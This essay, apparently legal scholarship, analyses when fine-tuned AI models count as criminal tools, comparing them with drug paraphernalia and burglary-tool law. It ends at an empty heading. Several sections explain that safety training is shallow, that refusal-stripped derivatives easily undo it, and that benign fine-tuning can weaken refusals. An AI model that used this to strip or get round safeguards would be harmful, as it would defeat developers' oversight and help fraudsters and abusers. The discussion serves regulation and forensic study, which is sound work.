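# When a fine-tuned AI model counts as a tool designed for crime

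## What fine-tuning changes, and what makes a tool criminal in law

Most criminal law punishes harm that someone has done or tried to do. A smaller group of laws applies earlier, punishing people for making, selling or holding a thing because of the thing's purpose. These laws cover drug pipes, burglary tools, spyware and devices that break copy protection. A design test is a rule that makes a thing unlawful because of the purpose someone made or adapted it for. Legislators have begun to write design tests for artificial intelligence (AI), starting with software that produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Tennessee passed such a law in 2025 and Britain in 2026.

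These laws are awkward to apply to AI models. Anyone can alter a freely available model and pass it on, and the altered version may be a tool for criminals, researchers or both. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of what the alteration does to the model and of the several things lawyers mean by "designed".

### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, and hardly at all on rules a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The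 base model is the version its developer releases, before anyone else modifies it.

Some developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models through the company's servers, where the company can monitor use and cut people off. Others publish the weights. Anyone can run these open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, on their own computer and change them as they like, and nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are only several months behind the best private ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

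The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who retrains a general language model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Hospitals and law firms also have reasons to fine-tune models, such as for writing medical notes and legal drafts.

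Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, W + Δ, where W is the base model's weights and Δ is the change from the extra training. An adapter is a small file that holds only Δ, in compressed form. The common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a large grid of changes with the product of two thin strips. A grid of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, while two strips of 4,000 by 8 have 64,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of image models that imitate real people, explains that the base model's weights stay frozen. An adapter can't generate anything unless someone loads it together with the base model.

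A derivative is any model made by changing a base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar working definition, in which a derived model starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged with a third model. Copying only the design does not count. Families of derivatives grow quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 descendants of a single IBM language model, most of them made by outsiders or several steps removed from IBM. The model had eighteen direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were compressed copies.

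### What a derivative keeps

Fine-tuning slightly adjusts the values that pre-training produced, so a fine-tuned model keeps nearly all of its base model's abilities. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined models' internals and found small, localized changes that barely altered their capabilities. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied one ability, keeping track of the things a text mentions, in three fine-tuned versions of a model. The circuit responsible, the group of internal components that together perform the task, was still present in all three and worked the same way, though fine-tuning had strengthened it.

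That was one task, and the base model could already do it. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) looked at tasks that a model initially did badly, and found that new circuits emerged. So fine-tuning can add abilities as well as sharpen existing ones. It is much worse at removing them, which is why the 2023 paper called for other methods of deleting unsafe abilities.

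Developers usually train a chat model to decline harmful requests after it has acquired its knowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that if fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits, this safety training is shallow too, and others can easily undo it. A refusal-stripped model, which someone has altered so that it no longer declines requests, may therefore only expose knowledge that its base model already had.

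Almost every derivative, however harmful its purpose, can still do many lawful things, so a legal rule that spares any tool "capable of lawful use" would spare nearly all of them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point by classifying a general-purpose model fine-tuned for one task as still general-purpose. Fine-tuning also raises a legal question about the original developer, who supplied most of the ability that a harmful derivative uses and may have had no idea that anyone would make it.

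### Why a model shows little of its purpose

A customs officer can see roughly what lock picks are for by looking at them, but can't tell what an AI model is for by reading the numbers in its file. Nobel and colleagues compare the problem to a cake, because nobody can take one apart and confidently name every ingredient and how the baker combined them.

Specialists can do somewhat better than the officer. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method for working out from weights alone which model descends from which. Even after the researchers compressed every model in three families, they identified the original in each family and the direction of all 37 parent-child links. The method does not show which models went into a merger, though, or what a model was designed to do.

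*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) comes closer to showing a model's purpose. The researchers fed ordinary web text to a base model and to a version fine-tuned on one narrow subject, then compared the models' internal signals on the first few words. The difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced signals related to cooking. Across 33 such models, an AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at naming the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A forensic expert could plausibly give evidence of this kind. But the expert would need the base model for comparison, the test models were unusually narrow, and mixing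 ordinary data into the training mostly removed the trace.

Evidence of a model's behaviour is easier to collect. An examiner sends the model requests and records how often it complies and how good the answers are. But a lack of refusals does not prove that anyone planned to remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Someone who wanted only a better recipe assistant could therefore end up with a chatbot that refuses fewer harmful requests.

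The remaining evidence is what people write about the model. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, without running any of them. They used names, tags and descriptions, which often named the person depicted. This method fails when uploaders are careful about what they write. The standard document is the model card, a published description of a model's purpose, training and limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Cards accompanied 99.6% of them, but only 75.2% had fields specific to safety and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, and developers rarely disclosed which other models had shaped theirs. Obscure adapters probably come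 with less documentation than these popular models.

### Four questions inside "designed for crime"

Suppose a toolmaker produces lock picks for hobbyists. The picks open most front doors, nearly all the buyers are locksmiths, and a dealer advertises them with the words "get into any house". Whether the picks were "designed for burglary" depends on whether the legal test is the maker's purpose, what the picks can do, who buys them, or how they are advertised.

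One question is what the maker intended. For a model, the best evidence is usually the choice of training data, along with the maker's messages about the project. The answer favors the toolmaker, whatever the dealer wrote later.

Another test is what a tool's features suit it for. For a fine-tuned model, the answer depends heavily on what the court examines. The whole model, W + Δ, is a general-purpose model with a harmful specialty, but the fine-tuning change, Δ, may do nothing beyond that specialty. A defendant will naturally want the court to examine the whole model. The law has rarely had to separate an object from its alteration so sharply.

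A third question is what people mostly use the model for. This is very hard to answer for open-weight models, because sharing sites can count downloads but nobody can see how people use the models on private computers. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to tell legitimate from malicious use once weights are public.

The last kind of evidence is how people sell the tool, including its name, description, price, instructions and place of sale. This evidence is easy to gather and easy for a jury to follow, but it is also the easiest to fake, since a seller can change a description in a minute without changing the product.

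### Making, supplying, possessing, and what the defendant must know

A design test can apply to anyone who makes, supplies or merely possesses a tool, and these people may know very different amounts about it. Whoever fine-tuned a model saw the training data. A stranger who reposts a compressed copy may have read only the description, and someone who downloads that copy may not have read even the description. Possession also depends on how people get access. A customer who sends requests to a company's server never holds the weights, while everyone who runs an open-weight model has a full copy.

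Legislatures and courts treat the three acts differently. The British offence for abuse-image generators covers making, adapting, possessing and supplying them, and "adapting" describes fine-tuning fairly well. In the United States, prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated abuse images. Hayes (2026) reports in *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that an appeals court dismissed the charge of possessing virtual material. A court could reason differently about a model that makes such images.

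Criminal liability normally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. The knowledge or intent that the prosecution must prove is called scienter. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains, most ordinary American offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. The defendant need not have known that the conduct was unlawful, except in some offences that require wilfulness. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them.

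The standard is higher when someone else commits the crime. Responsibility for a wrong that another person commits with one's product or help is called contributory liability, or more often secondary liability in criminal law, and it generally requires an intention that the crime succeed. Tailored help is better evidence of that intention than a general service is. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions that depended on intent. Staff at the classified-advertising site Backpage rewrote prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation and coached the advertisers, and three officers were convicted at trial after two others had pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

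A design offence avoids much of this difficulty, because making or selling the thing is itself the crime and the prosecution need not wait for a user to commit another. Many design tests are also objective, meaning that courts classify a thing by its features, sale and likely use rather than by the defendant's private intentions. Even under an objective test, the prosecution may have to prove scienter, or guilty knowledge. For example, a court can classify a pipe as drug equipment from its shape and the display around it, even if the shopkeeper sincerely regards it as sculpture, but the prosecution may still have to prove that the shopkeeper knew about the shape and the display.

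### Four example models

Four hypothetical models, with facts modelled on real ones, show how far the answers can diverge.

| Model | Base | Training data | Published description | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-image adapter | An open-weight image generator | Abuse photographs, some of known victims | A neutral name that suggests a lighting style; no mention of children | Members of an offender forum make CSAM with it; no known lawful use |
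| Refusal-stripped chatbot | The unmodified base model in the last row | No criminal material; the alteration removes refusals and adds no knowledge | "For unrestricted research" | Fiction, private chat, document work, security research, some fraud |
| Security-testing model | The same base model | Public reports of software flaws, and exercises in finding and fixing them | For authorised security testers; forbids use on systems without the owner's consent | Security firms test clients' networks; thieves use it to break in |
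| Unmodified base model | None | Broad text and computer code | A full model card, with a policy that bans criminal use | Customer service, coding, research; also the parent of the two models above |

The abuse-image adapter has close real-world counterparts. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such imagery, counted 202 models on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. Because the sales evidence in the example is innocent and all the other evidence is incriminating, a prosecutor needs the training data. The foundation notes that an adapter sometimes retains the filenames of its training images, but people can remove them.

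Removing a chatbot's refusals is deliberate, but it does not show whether the maker intended the tool for crime. The phrase "unrestricted research" could be an honest description or a hint at criminal use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) calls removing refusals "a deliberate design choice", yet classed only a quarter of the applications it found running on these models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Those figures count applications rather than users, so they do not show what most users do.

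The security-testing model is dual-use, with substantial lawful uses and criminal ones. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points before a thief does, and both use the same skills. Examining the model's weights would not reveal whether the owner agreed to an attack. Some months after release, a security company published a report that thieves were using the model. The maker read the report and left the model online, which complicates the maker's position.

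The unmodified base model seems the least like a criminal tool of the four, but it supplied nearly all the ability of the two models derived from it. Its developer published a policy against criminal use and did not know who would fine-tune the model or why. The developer also had no simple way to prevent tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes training that makes safeguards harder to remove as promising but so far hard to make robust. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harm.

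## Drug paraphernalia: judging an object by its features and its sale

By the late 1970s, American shops were openly selling equipment for taking illegal drugs. Many states and towns passed laws against these "head shops", but courts struck down many of the laws because they did not make clear which objects they covered. In 1979 the Drug Enforcement Administration wrote the Model Drug Paraphernalia Act for states to copy. *Drug Paraphernalia* (Bybee and DeFranco, 1991), a Justice Department manual for prosecutors, reprints the Act with its drafters' comments.

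The drafters started from the view that no object is unlawful in itself. An object became paraphernalia only if people used it with illegal drugs, or intended or designed it for that use. In their example, shops can freely sell a spoon, a syringe and surgical tubing, but the three become paraphernalia when an addict assembles them to melt and inject heroin. An object counted as "designed" for drug use if that was its only or main purpose, as with a device for making marijuana more potent.

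The Model Act listed fourteen factors to help courts decide whether an object was paraphernalia. Six concern the owner and the surroundings: the owner's statements about the object, the owner's drug convictions, other evidence of the owner's intent, drug residue, and how close the object was to drugs or to a drug offence. The other eight concern the object's sale and use, including instructions, advertising and display. The Act made it a crime to possess paraphernalia with intent to use it, to advertise it, or to make or supply it when one knew, or reasonably should have known, that someone would use it with drugs. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia adopted some version, according to *United States v. Mishra* (1992), a federal appeals decision from the Third Circuit.

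The Supreme Court first considered a drug paraphernalia law in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence for any business selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called The Flipside argued that nobody could tell what this covered, and the Court rejected the argument. It read "designed for use" as a reference to the manufacturer's design, which covered at least the items that people principally use with illegal drugs because of their features. It read "marketed for use" as a reference to the shop's own display and promotion, and reasoned that a shop can hardly market goods for a purpose without intending that purpose. The Court also saw nothing irrational in regulating items that have some lawful uses.

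Because The Flipside sued before the village had enforced the ordinance, it had to show that the wording was vague in every possible application. That was difficult because the ordinance clearly covered some items, such as specially made pipes and roach clips, which hold the last of a marijuana cigarette. The decision established that these laws could stand, but it left the status of ordinary objects to be decided in later prosecutions.

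### The text of § 863

Dealers responded to the state laws by selling through the mail. Congress banned that trade in 1986 and replaced the ban in 1990 with the current statute, 21 U.S.C. § 863, which also covers sales within a state. *Drug paraphernalia*, as the section is titled, makes it a crime to sell paraphernalia or offer it for sale, to send it by mail or interstate commerce, or to import or export it, with a maximum prison term of three years. Unlike the Model Act, the section does not punish people merely for making or possessing paraphernalia.

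Subsection (d) defines paraphernalia as any equipment, product or material "primarily intended or designed for use" in making, preparing, concealing or taking a drug that federal law forbids people to possess. It then gives fifteen examples. Some are specific to drugs, such as bongs (water pipes for marijuana) and kits for turning cocaine into a smokable form. Others are much broader. The first, pipes of metal, wood, glass and other materials, could include an ordinary tobacco pipe.

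Subsection (e) lists eight factors that a court may consider along with any other relevant evidence:

- instructions that come with the item;
- descriptive materials that explain or show its use;
- national and local advertising;
- the way the seller displays it;
- whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of such goods, such as a licensed tobacco dealer;
- the item's share of the business's total sales;
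- the existence and extent of lawful uses in the community;
- expert testimony.

These are the last eight factors in the Model Act. Congress left out the six about the owner and the surroundings.

Subsection (f) exempts anyone whom local, state or federal law authorises to make, possess or distribute the items. It also exempts items traditionally intended for use with tobacco, if they are traded in the normal lawful course of business.

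### Whose intention counts

Congress also left out the Model Act's statement of what a supplier had to know. That made "primarily intended" hard to interpret, because the phrase does not specify whose intention matters. Kleine-Kracht (1993), in *Resolving Statutory Ambiguity with a Split Scienter Approach*, found three readings among the federal appeals courts. The Eighth Circuit judged the item by objective evidence. The Sixth and Tenth Circuits required proof of the seller's own intent. The Second and Third Circuits relied on an item's features if its maker had designed it for drugs, and on the seller's state of mind if it had several uses.

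*Mishra* shows how the mixed approach worked. Akhil Mishra sold pipes, bongs, scales and inositol at three shops in Pittsburgh. Inositol has lawful uses, but dealers also mix it into cocaine. For dual-purpose goods, the Third Circuit required proof that Mishra contemplated, or in the circumstances reasonably expected, that buyers would use them with drugs. A jury could infer this from his displays and advertising. For a bong, prosecutors only had to prove that he knew what kind of object it was.

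In *United States v. Schneiderman* (1992), agents had seized mostly dual-purpose goods from a New York business, including scales, rolling papers and small envelopes. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that the statute was too vague because it required no guilty knowledge. The Second Circuit reinstated them. It held that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intent, but it defined that intent as knowing there was a strong probability of drug use, so a seller could meet the standard without wanting anyone to take drugs.

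### What the Supreme Court decided in *Posters 'N' Things*

The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). Lana Acty's company ran a diet-aid store, an art gallery and a general shop in Iowa. In 1990 officers searched her home and business and found pipes, bongs, scales, roach clips and powders for diluting drugs, as well as advertisements for "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits". A jury convicted Acty and the company of paraphernalia offences. It also convicted Acty of money laundering and of helping others make and distribute cocaine. She received nine years in prison for all her offences.

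The majority divided paraphernalia into two categories. One is items "designed for use" with drugs, meaning items whose features show that this is their purpose. A bong qualifies because its other uses, such as holding flowers, are contrived. The seller's intentions do not affect its classification.

"Primarily intended" was the harder phrase. The majority read it as referring to an item's likely use, even though it sounds like a description of someone's state of mind, and gave several reasons. The phrase introduces the list of fifteen examples, which suggests that some of those objects qualify regardless of what a particular seller intends. The eight factors mostly concern how people actually use an item, and Congress had dropped the Model Act's factors about the owner's statements and intent. The tobacco exemption depends on traditional use, which no single seller can determine. Other federal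 statutes also use similar wording in an objective sense. One defines a youth center as a place intended primarily for people under 18.

Under an objective test, courts can still consider how an object is sold. The majority explained in a footnote that scales and razor blades are not generally drug paraphernalia, but those in a particular shop can be, because of how the shop displays and sells them. Identical scales can therefore be paraphernalia in one shop and not in another. The test depends on how customers in general are likely to use the object, so a box of paper clips does not become paraphernalia just because one customer remarks that they would make good roach clips.

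Classifying Acty's goods as paraphernalia did not by itself make her guilty. The statute does not contain the word "knowingly", but courts presume that a crime requires a guilty state of mind unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The Supreme Court considered requiring proof that the seller's purpose was drug use, but rejected this because a seller's purpose is to sell, and most sellers do not care what happens to the goods afterwards. A purpose requirement would acquit anyone who could show such indifference. The Court instead required that the seller know that customers in general are likely to use the item with illegal drugs. The seller need not know what a particular buyer will do, or that the item meets the legal definition of paraphernalia. This requirement applies to both categories.

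Acty also argued that the statute was too vague to enforce against her. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the list named many of her goods, the factors guided the police, and the knowledge requirement protected people who did not know what they were selling. Because Acty had run a full-scale head shop, the Court did not decide how the law would apply to a legitimate merchant who sold only goods with both lawful and unlawful uses, such as scales, razor blades and mirrors.

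Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought a seller's intention should be enough to turn an ordinary item into paraphernalia. Otherwise, he argued, "primarily intended" would add nothing to "designed". He gave the example of a drugstore owner who tells a buyer how to take drugs with a drinking straw, and who in his view has sold paraphernalia. Under the majority's test, the straw would not be paraphernalia, because one such conversation would not change what customers generally do with straws. The test can therefore fail to cover a seller who plainly wants to help a criminal, if most of the goods go to lawful users.

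### Defences based on lawful use

Jeffrey Doles ran a shop in Wyoming called Hip Hop Hippies. Local police confiscated about 176 pipes and other items in 2005, but a state jury acquitted him and he reopened. Federal prosecutors then charged him under § 863. His lawyer argued that the goods were mainly for tobacco and medicinal herbs, but a federal jury convicted him. The Tenth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Doles* (2009), which is not binding precedent.

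The appeal concerned which evidence the jury should have heard. The trial judge had excluded the state acquittal and a remark by Doles that a lawyer had told him the shop was legal. These might explain why he thought he was allowed to sell the pipes, but they didn't show what he thought customers did with them. The judge had admitted evidence that Doles answered the shop's telephone with "4-20", a greeting among marijuana smokers, and that an employee had marijuana in a grinder identical to those on sale. This evidence was relevant to what Doles knew about his customers.

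The Fourth Circuit made the same distinction in *United States v. Myers* (1996). Dwain Myers, who sold bongs and onyx pipes in West Virginia, wanted to testify that distributors and similar shops had assured him the goods were legal. The court held that his belief was irrelevant because misunderstanding the law is not a defense, although misunderstanding how customers will use the goods can be.

When the likely use of an object is in dispute, courts often rely on experts. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. 57,261 Items of Drug Paraphernalia* (1989) concerned ceramic pipes, water pipes and cigarette holders that an importer said were for tobacco. The government's experts testified that the goods suited marijuana and were poor for tobacco because the pipes had very small bowls, metal screens and extra air holes, and several people could smoke from one water pipe at once. The importer's own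 shop also sold "coke spoons" and powders for diluting cocaine, which was strong evidence that it knew how customers would use the goods.

Customs officials made the broadest use of circumstantial evidence. The Solopipe was a metal pocket pipe with a built-in lighter, and its importer marketed it only for tobacco. In *Protest # 2704-08-101223; Admissibility of "Solopipe"®; Drug paraphernalia; 21 U.S.C. § 863* (2008), U.S. Customs and Border Protection accepted for the sake of argument that the instructions and descriptions favored the importer. Disabled people had also given testimonials that they valued a pipe they could use with one hand. But officials searched online and found that most references to the product in the first ten pages of results described it as a marijuana pipe. The distributor also sold wired cigarette papers, which are on the statutory list, and tools for splitting cigars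 to refill them with marijuana. No expert had testified to any lawful use. The agency concluded that customers were likely to use the pipe for marijuana and refused to let it into the country.

This evidence was weaker than that in *57,261 Items*. The importer's lawyer pointed out that there were more than 17,000 search results, and one of the results the agency quoted was a joking gadget review. People who write about a product online may not resemble its buyers. The agency was also only deciding whether to admit goods, so it did not have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt.

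### Labels, novelties and spare parts

Labelling a pipe "for tobacco use only" has rarely helped a seller. Bybee and DeFranco cite a Kansas court that compared the label "not intended for illegal use" to marking a firecracker "not intended to explode". An Illinois court was also unpersuaded by a tobacco disclaimer in a catalogue. Such labels fail because they are only the seller's statement, and the legal question is what customers will probably do.

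Other sellers invented a harmless use. One company imported 200,000 four-inch glass tubes from Taiwan and described them on customs forms as "stirrers". Adding a screen to such a tube makes a crack pipe. When a customs agent called to ask the price of "stems", the street name for the pipes, the company quoted him a price. It later told him he would need three references to buy any. Sellers of drink stirrers would rarely ask for references, and a federal court found good reason to suspect that the tubes were meant for drug use. However, the court was reviewing a search warrant, which requires much less evidence than a conviction.

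Dealers in generic containers fared better than sellers who relied on clever labels, because the federal law left a gap. In the same case, the court thought the statute could cover tiny plastic bags, which a distributor had imported by the million. But the Second Circuit later held in *United States v. Lin* that cocaine vials fell outside the federal law, because the Model Act had listed them and Congress had not. The federal definition also omits the Model Act's express reference to packaging drugs.

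Sellers might also cite a patent as a sign of official approval. Bybee and DeFranco advise prosecutors to keep patents out of evidence, because an invention can qualify for one if it has any lawful use, even a minor and inefficient one. Section 863 concerns the primary use, so selling a patentable pipe can still be a crime.

### The exemptions and legal cannabis

The tobacco exemption is narrow. In 1988 Congress changed its wording from "primarily intended" to "traditionally intended", and courts have since looked for an established custom of smoking tobacco with the item. Bybee and DeFranco argue that the custom must be American and current, so a seller can't rely on the use of water pipes for tobacco in other countries. One federal court found it irrelevant that people had smoked tobacco in onyx pipes hundreds of years ago.

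The exemption for authorised people became more important once states began to legalise cannabis. The definition of paraphernalia refers to federal drug law, so a state can't remove bongs from it by legalising the drug. But the U.S. Code exempts anyone whom state law authorises to make, possess or distribute the items. A shop with a state licence to sell cannabis pipes seems to qualify. It is less clear that merely repealing a ban counts as authorisation. The US Court of International Trade read the exemption broadly in 2022, when it ruled that Eteros Technologies could import parts for a cannabis-trimming machine into Washington because that state's law allowed them.

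This exemption depends on the person and the place, regardless of the object's features. A similar rule for AI could protect an authorised security tester while forbidding an unauthorised person to sell the same model.

### Applying the factors to the refusal-stripped chatbot

Section 863 covers only drugs, and the Model Act's drafters said their definition did not extend to intangible property. The method can still apply elsewhere. Tennessee's 2025 law on software for making child abuse images reuses the factor list. Suppose a legislature banned selling or supplying software "primarily intended or designed for use" in fraud and listed the same eight factors. A prosecutor who charged the maker of the refusal-stripped chatbot would have mixed evidence.

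| Factor | Evidence about the chatbot | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and advertising | "For unrestricted research"; no mention of fraud | The maker, slightly |
| Display | A general model-sharing site, or a forum for fraudsters | Depends on the site |
| Legitimate supplier | The uploader's other models and customers | Depends on the uploader |
| Share of sales | Little evidence if downloads are free | Neither side |
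| Lawful uses in the community | Fiction, private chat, document work, security research | The maker |
| Expert testimony | Can show that the model refuses less, but not why people use it | Neither side clearly |

The "designed for use" category would not cover the chatbot, because a language model has thousands of plausible uses, compared with one for a bong. The experts in the *57,261 Items* case could point to features that made the pipes bad for tobacco, such as the tiny bowls, but removing a chatbot's refusals need not make it any worse at summarising a contract or writing a story.

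The prosecutor would have little more success with "primarily intended". The test would be what users in general are likely to do with the chatbot, and only some of its known users commit fraud. The 10a Labs count of applications does not show that most people use such models for crime. The maker may well know that a few users are fraudsters, but *Posters 'N' Things* requires knowledge about customers in general. Even a maker who privately hoped to help fraudsters could escape conviction under the majority's test, though probably not under Scalia's.

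The prosecutor's best argument would be that the court should examine the alteration rather than the whole model. An Ohio case that Bybee and DeFranco cite is a partial precedent. In that case, an expert testified that a wooden pipe was suitable for tobacco, but not with the metal screen the shop sold with it. The base model can already summarise contracts, so the alteration matters mainly for requests the base model would refuse. A larger share of those requests will be criminal, but they will also include violent fiction and legitimate security research, so the prosecutor would still need evidence of what most people want from the alteration. The maker would reply that the statute concerns the item supplied, which is the complete model.

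The abuse-image adapter would be an easier case under a similar law covering abuse images. The adapter is a separate file, so the court would not have to separate the change from a larger product. All its known users make illegal images with it, and its neutral name would protect the maker no more than a tobacco label protects a pipe seller. The maker chose the training photographs, which is strong evidence that the maker knew what the adapter was for.

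The way an item is displayed is more useful evidence for scales in a head shop than for a model file, which can be copied without the display. If someone posted the refusal-stripped chatbot on a fraud forum with a guide to writing scam emails, that person might be supplying criminal software even though the original maker was not. The law could punish such dealers without banning the model everywhere. But a buyer could copy the file to an ordinary sharing site within minutes, and the next person to download it would see none of the incriminating evidence.

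The method in the Solopipe ruling would be risky for makers of AI models, because a court that relied on search results could decide that a model was criminal based on what strangers wrote about it. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that explained how to commit a crime than about one that tidied a spreadsheet. Figures on actual use would be much better evidence, but they do not exist for open-weight models.

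The comparison with drug laws is also difficult because those laws concern use with particular substances, and an examiner can test the residue in a pipe. An email asking for an urgent payment may be fraudulent or honest, and a reader often can't tell which from the text alone. Even an expert who read every conversation with the chatbot might be unable to say how many were criminal.

A legislature could avoid these problems by banning refusal-stripped models by name. During the Supreme Court oral argument in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1993), a justice said that the government can prohibit switchblade knives even though they have lawful uses. Acty's lawyer agreed, as long as the statute named them. Such a ban would be far easier to enforce than the eight factors, but it would make criminals of the novelists and security researchers who now use these models lawfully.

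## Lock picks and burglary tools: judging the holder instead of the tool

Burglars use screwdrivers, crowbars and gloves, which millions of people own. Locksmiths use lock picks too, as do hobbyists who open locks for sport. A ban based on design would cover the hobbyists' picks but not the burglars' screwdrivers. Burglary law therefore mostly punishes people who hold a tool intending to break in or steal with it, instead of judging the tool by its design as drug paraphernalia laws do. The main difficulty is proving that intention.

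### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 for states to adapt. Section 5.06 makes it a misdemeanour to possess an "instrument of crime" with the purpose of using it criminally. The term covers anything "specially made or specially adapted for criminal use", such as a key filed down to open many locks. It also covers anything commonly used for crime, such as a crowbar, unless the circumstances rule out an unlawful purpose, as when a carpenter carries one to a building site.

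A tool's design helps determine whether it counts as an instrument, but design alone never makes the holder guilty. A museum curator who buys a famous safecracker's homemade drill has a specially made instrument but commits no offence, because the curator does not plan to use it to open safes.

The Code is stricter about weapons. Section 5.07 bans making, selling or possessing machine guns, metal knuckles and other weapons with "no common lawful purpose", with narrow exceptions. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner planned a crime. Such a ban burdens far fewer lawful owners than a ban on crowbars would.

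### Section 25 of the Theft Act

In England and Wales, section 25 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, for a person away from home to have "any article" for use in a burglary or theft. The article can be almost anything. In *R v Doukas* (1978), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a hotel waiter who carried his own bottles of wine, which he planned to sell to guests as the hotel's. The section then also covered cheating, which Parliament has since moved into fraud law.

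Section 25 gives design a limited role. Proof that someone had an article "made or adapted" for burglary or theft is evidence that they meant to use it that way. A jury can therefore infer a criminal purpose from homemade skeleton keys, but it can also believe an innocent explanation. If the article is an ordinary screwdriver, the prosecution needs other evidence of a criminal purpose. Parliament used the phrase "made or adapted" again in 2026 for AI image generators.

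The exemption for people at home does not always cover someone who lives in a car. In *R v Bundy* (1977), a homeless man argued that he was at home because he lived in his car. The Court of Appeal rejected this because he had been driving, and held that a car can be a home only while its owner has parked it somewhere to stay.

### California and Virginia

American states differ on how much possession proves. Section 466 of California's Penal Code lists lock picks, crowbars, screwdrivers, bump keys and many other things, but the prosecution must prove that the holder intended to break in. Thieves can shatter a car window by throwing a chip of porcelain from a spark plug at it, but in *People v. Gordon* (2001), a state appeals court held that these chips were not the kind of tool the statute covered. The legislature then added them to the list.

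Florida's statute doesn't list specific tools, and the Florida Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. State* (1988) that even a screwdriver can be a burglary tool. But the prosecution must prove that the defendant meant to use that particular tool for the crime, not just that he was carrying it while planning a burglary.

Section 18.2-94 of the Virginia Code treats possession of "such burglarious tools" by anyone except a licensed dealer as prima facie evidence of intent to commit burglary, robbery or larceny. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a conviction if nothing rebuts it, so a defendant who offers no explanation is more likely to be convicted than in California. The offence is a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. The wording leaves some doubt about which tools trigger the presumption. If "such" means tools that someone already holds with criminal intent, the presumption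 adds nothing. If it means any tool suitable for burglary, the presumption covers ordinary tools found in most toolboxes.

The US Constitution limits the use of presumptions to prove a crime. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the Supreme Court held that when a jury is free to reject a presumption, the presumed fact must be more likely than not to follow from the proven one, given the evidence in the case. Carrying a crowbar does not by itself make an intent to commit burglary more likely than not, but carrying one through a stranger's garden at 3 a.m. might.

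### How courts infer intent

In 1964, an off-duty police officer named Samuel Lasky heard a noise at the door of his flat near New York City and saw two men tiptoeing down the hallway. He had lived there for twelve years and recognised neither of them. Lasky chased them, caught one, named Peters, and found burglar's tools in his pocket. Peters said he had been visiting a girlfriend but would not name her. He pleaded guilty to possessing the tools and then challenged the search. In *Peters v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court was deciding only whether Lasky had good grounds for an arrest. It upheld the search, treating furtive movement and flight as strong signs of a guilty mind.

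Ordinary objects can be incriminating in combination. In *Minor v DPP* (1987), an English court upheld a conviction under section 25 for having petrol cans and a tube, which Minor and another man had taken to other people's cars to siphon petrol.

In *R v Ellames* (1974), the defendant had a bag of masks, gloves and weapons from a robbery and was trying to get rid of it. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because section 25 concerns future thefts, and disposing of the equipment from one robbery does not show an intention to commit another. The court also said that the prosecution need not identify a particular planned theft, and that the holder may intend the article for someone else's use. But the intention must be firm. In *R v Hargreaves* (1985), the Court of Appeal held that it was not enough that a man might have used an article if he got the chance.

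### Devices for stealing cars

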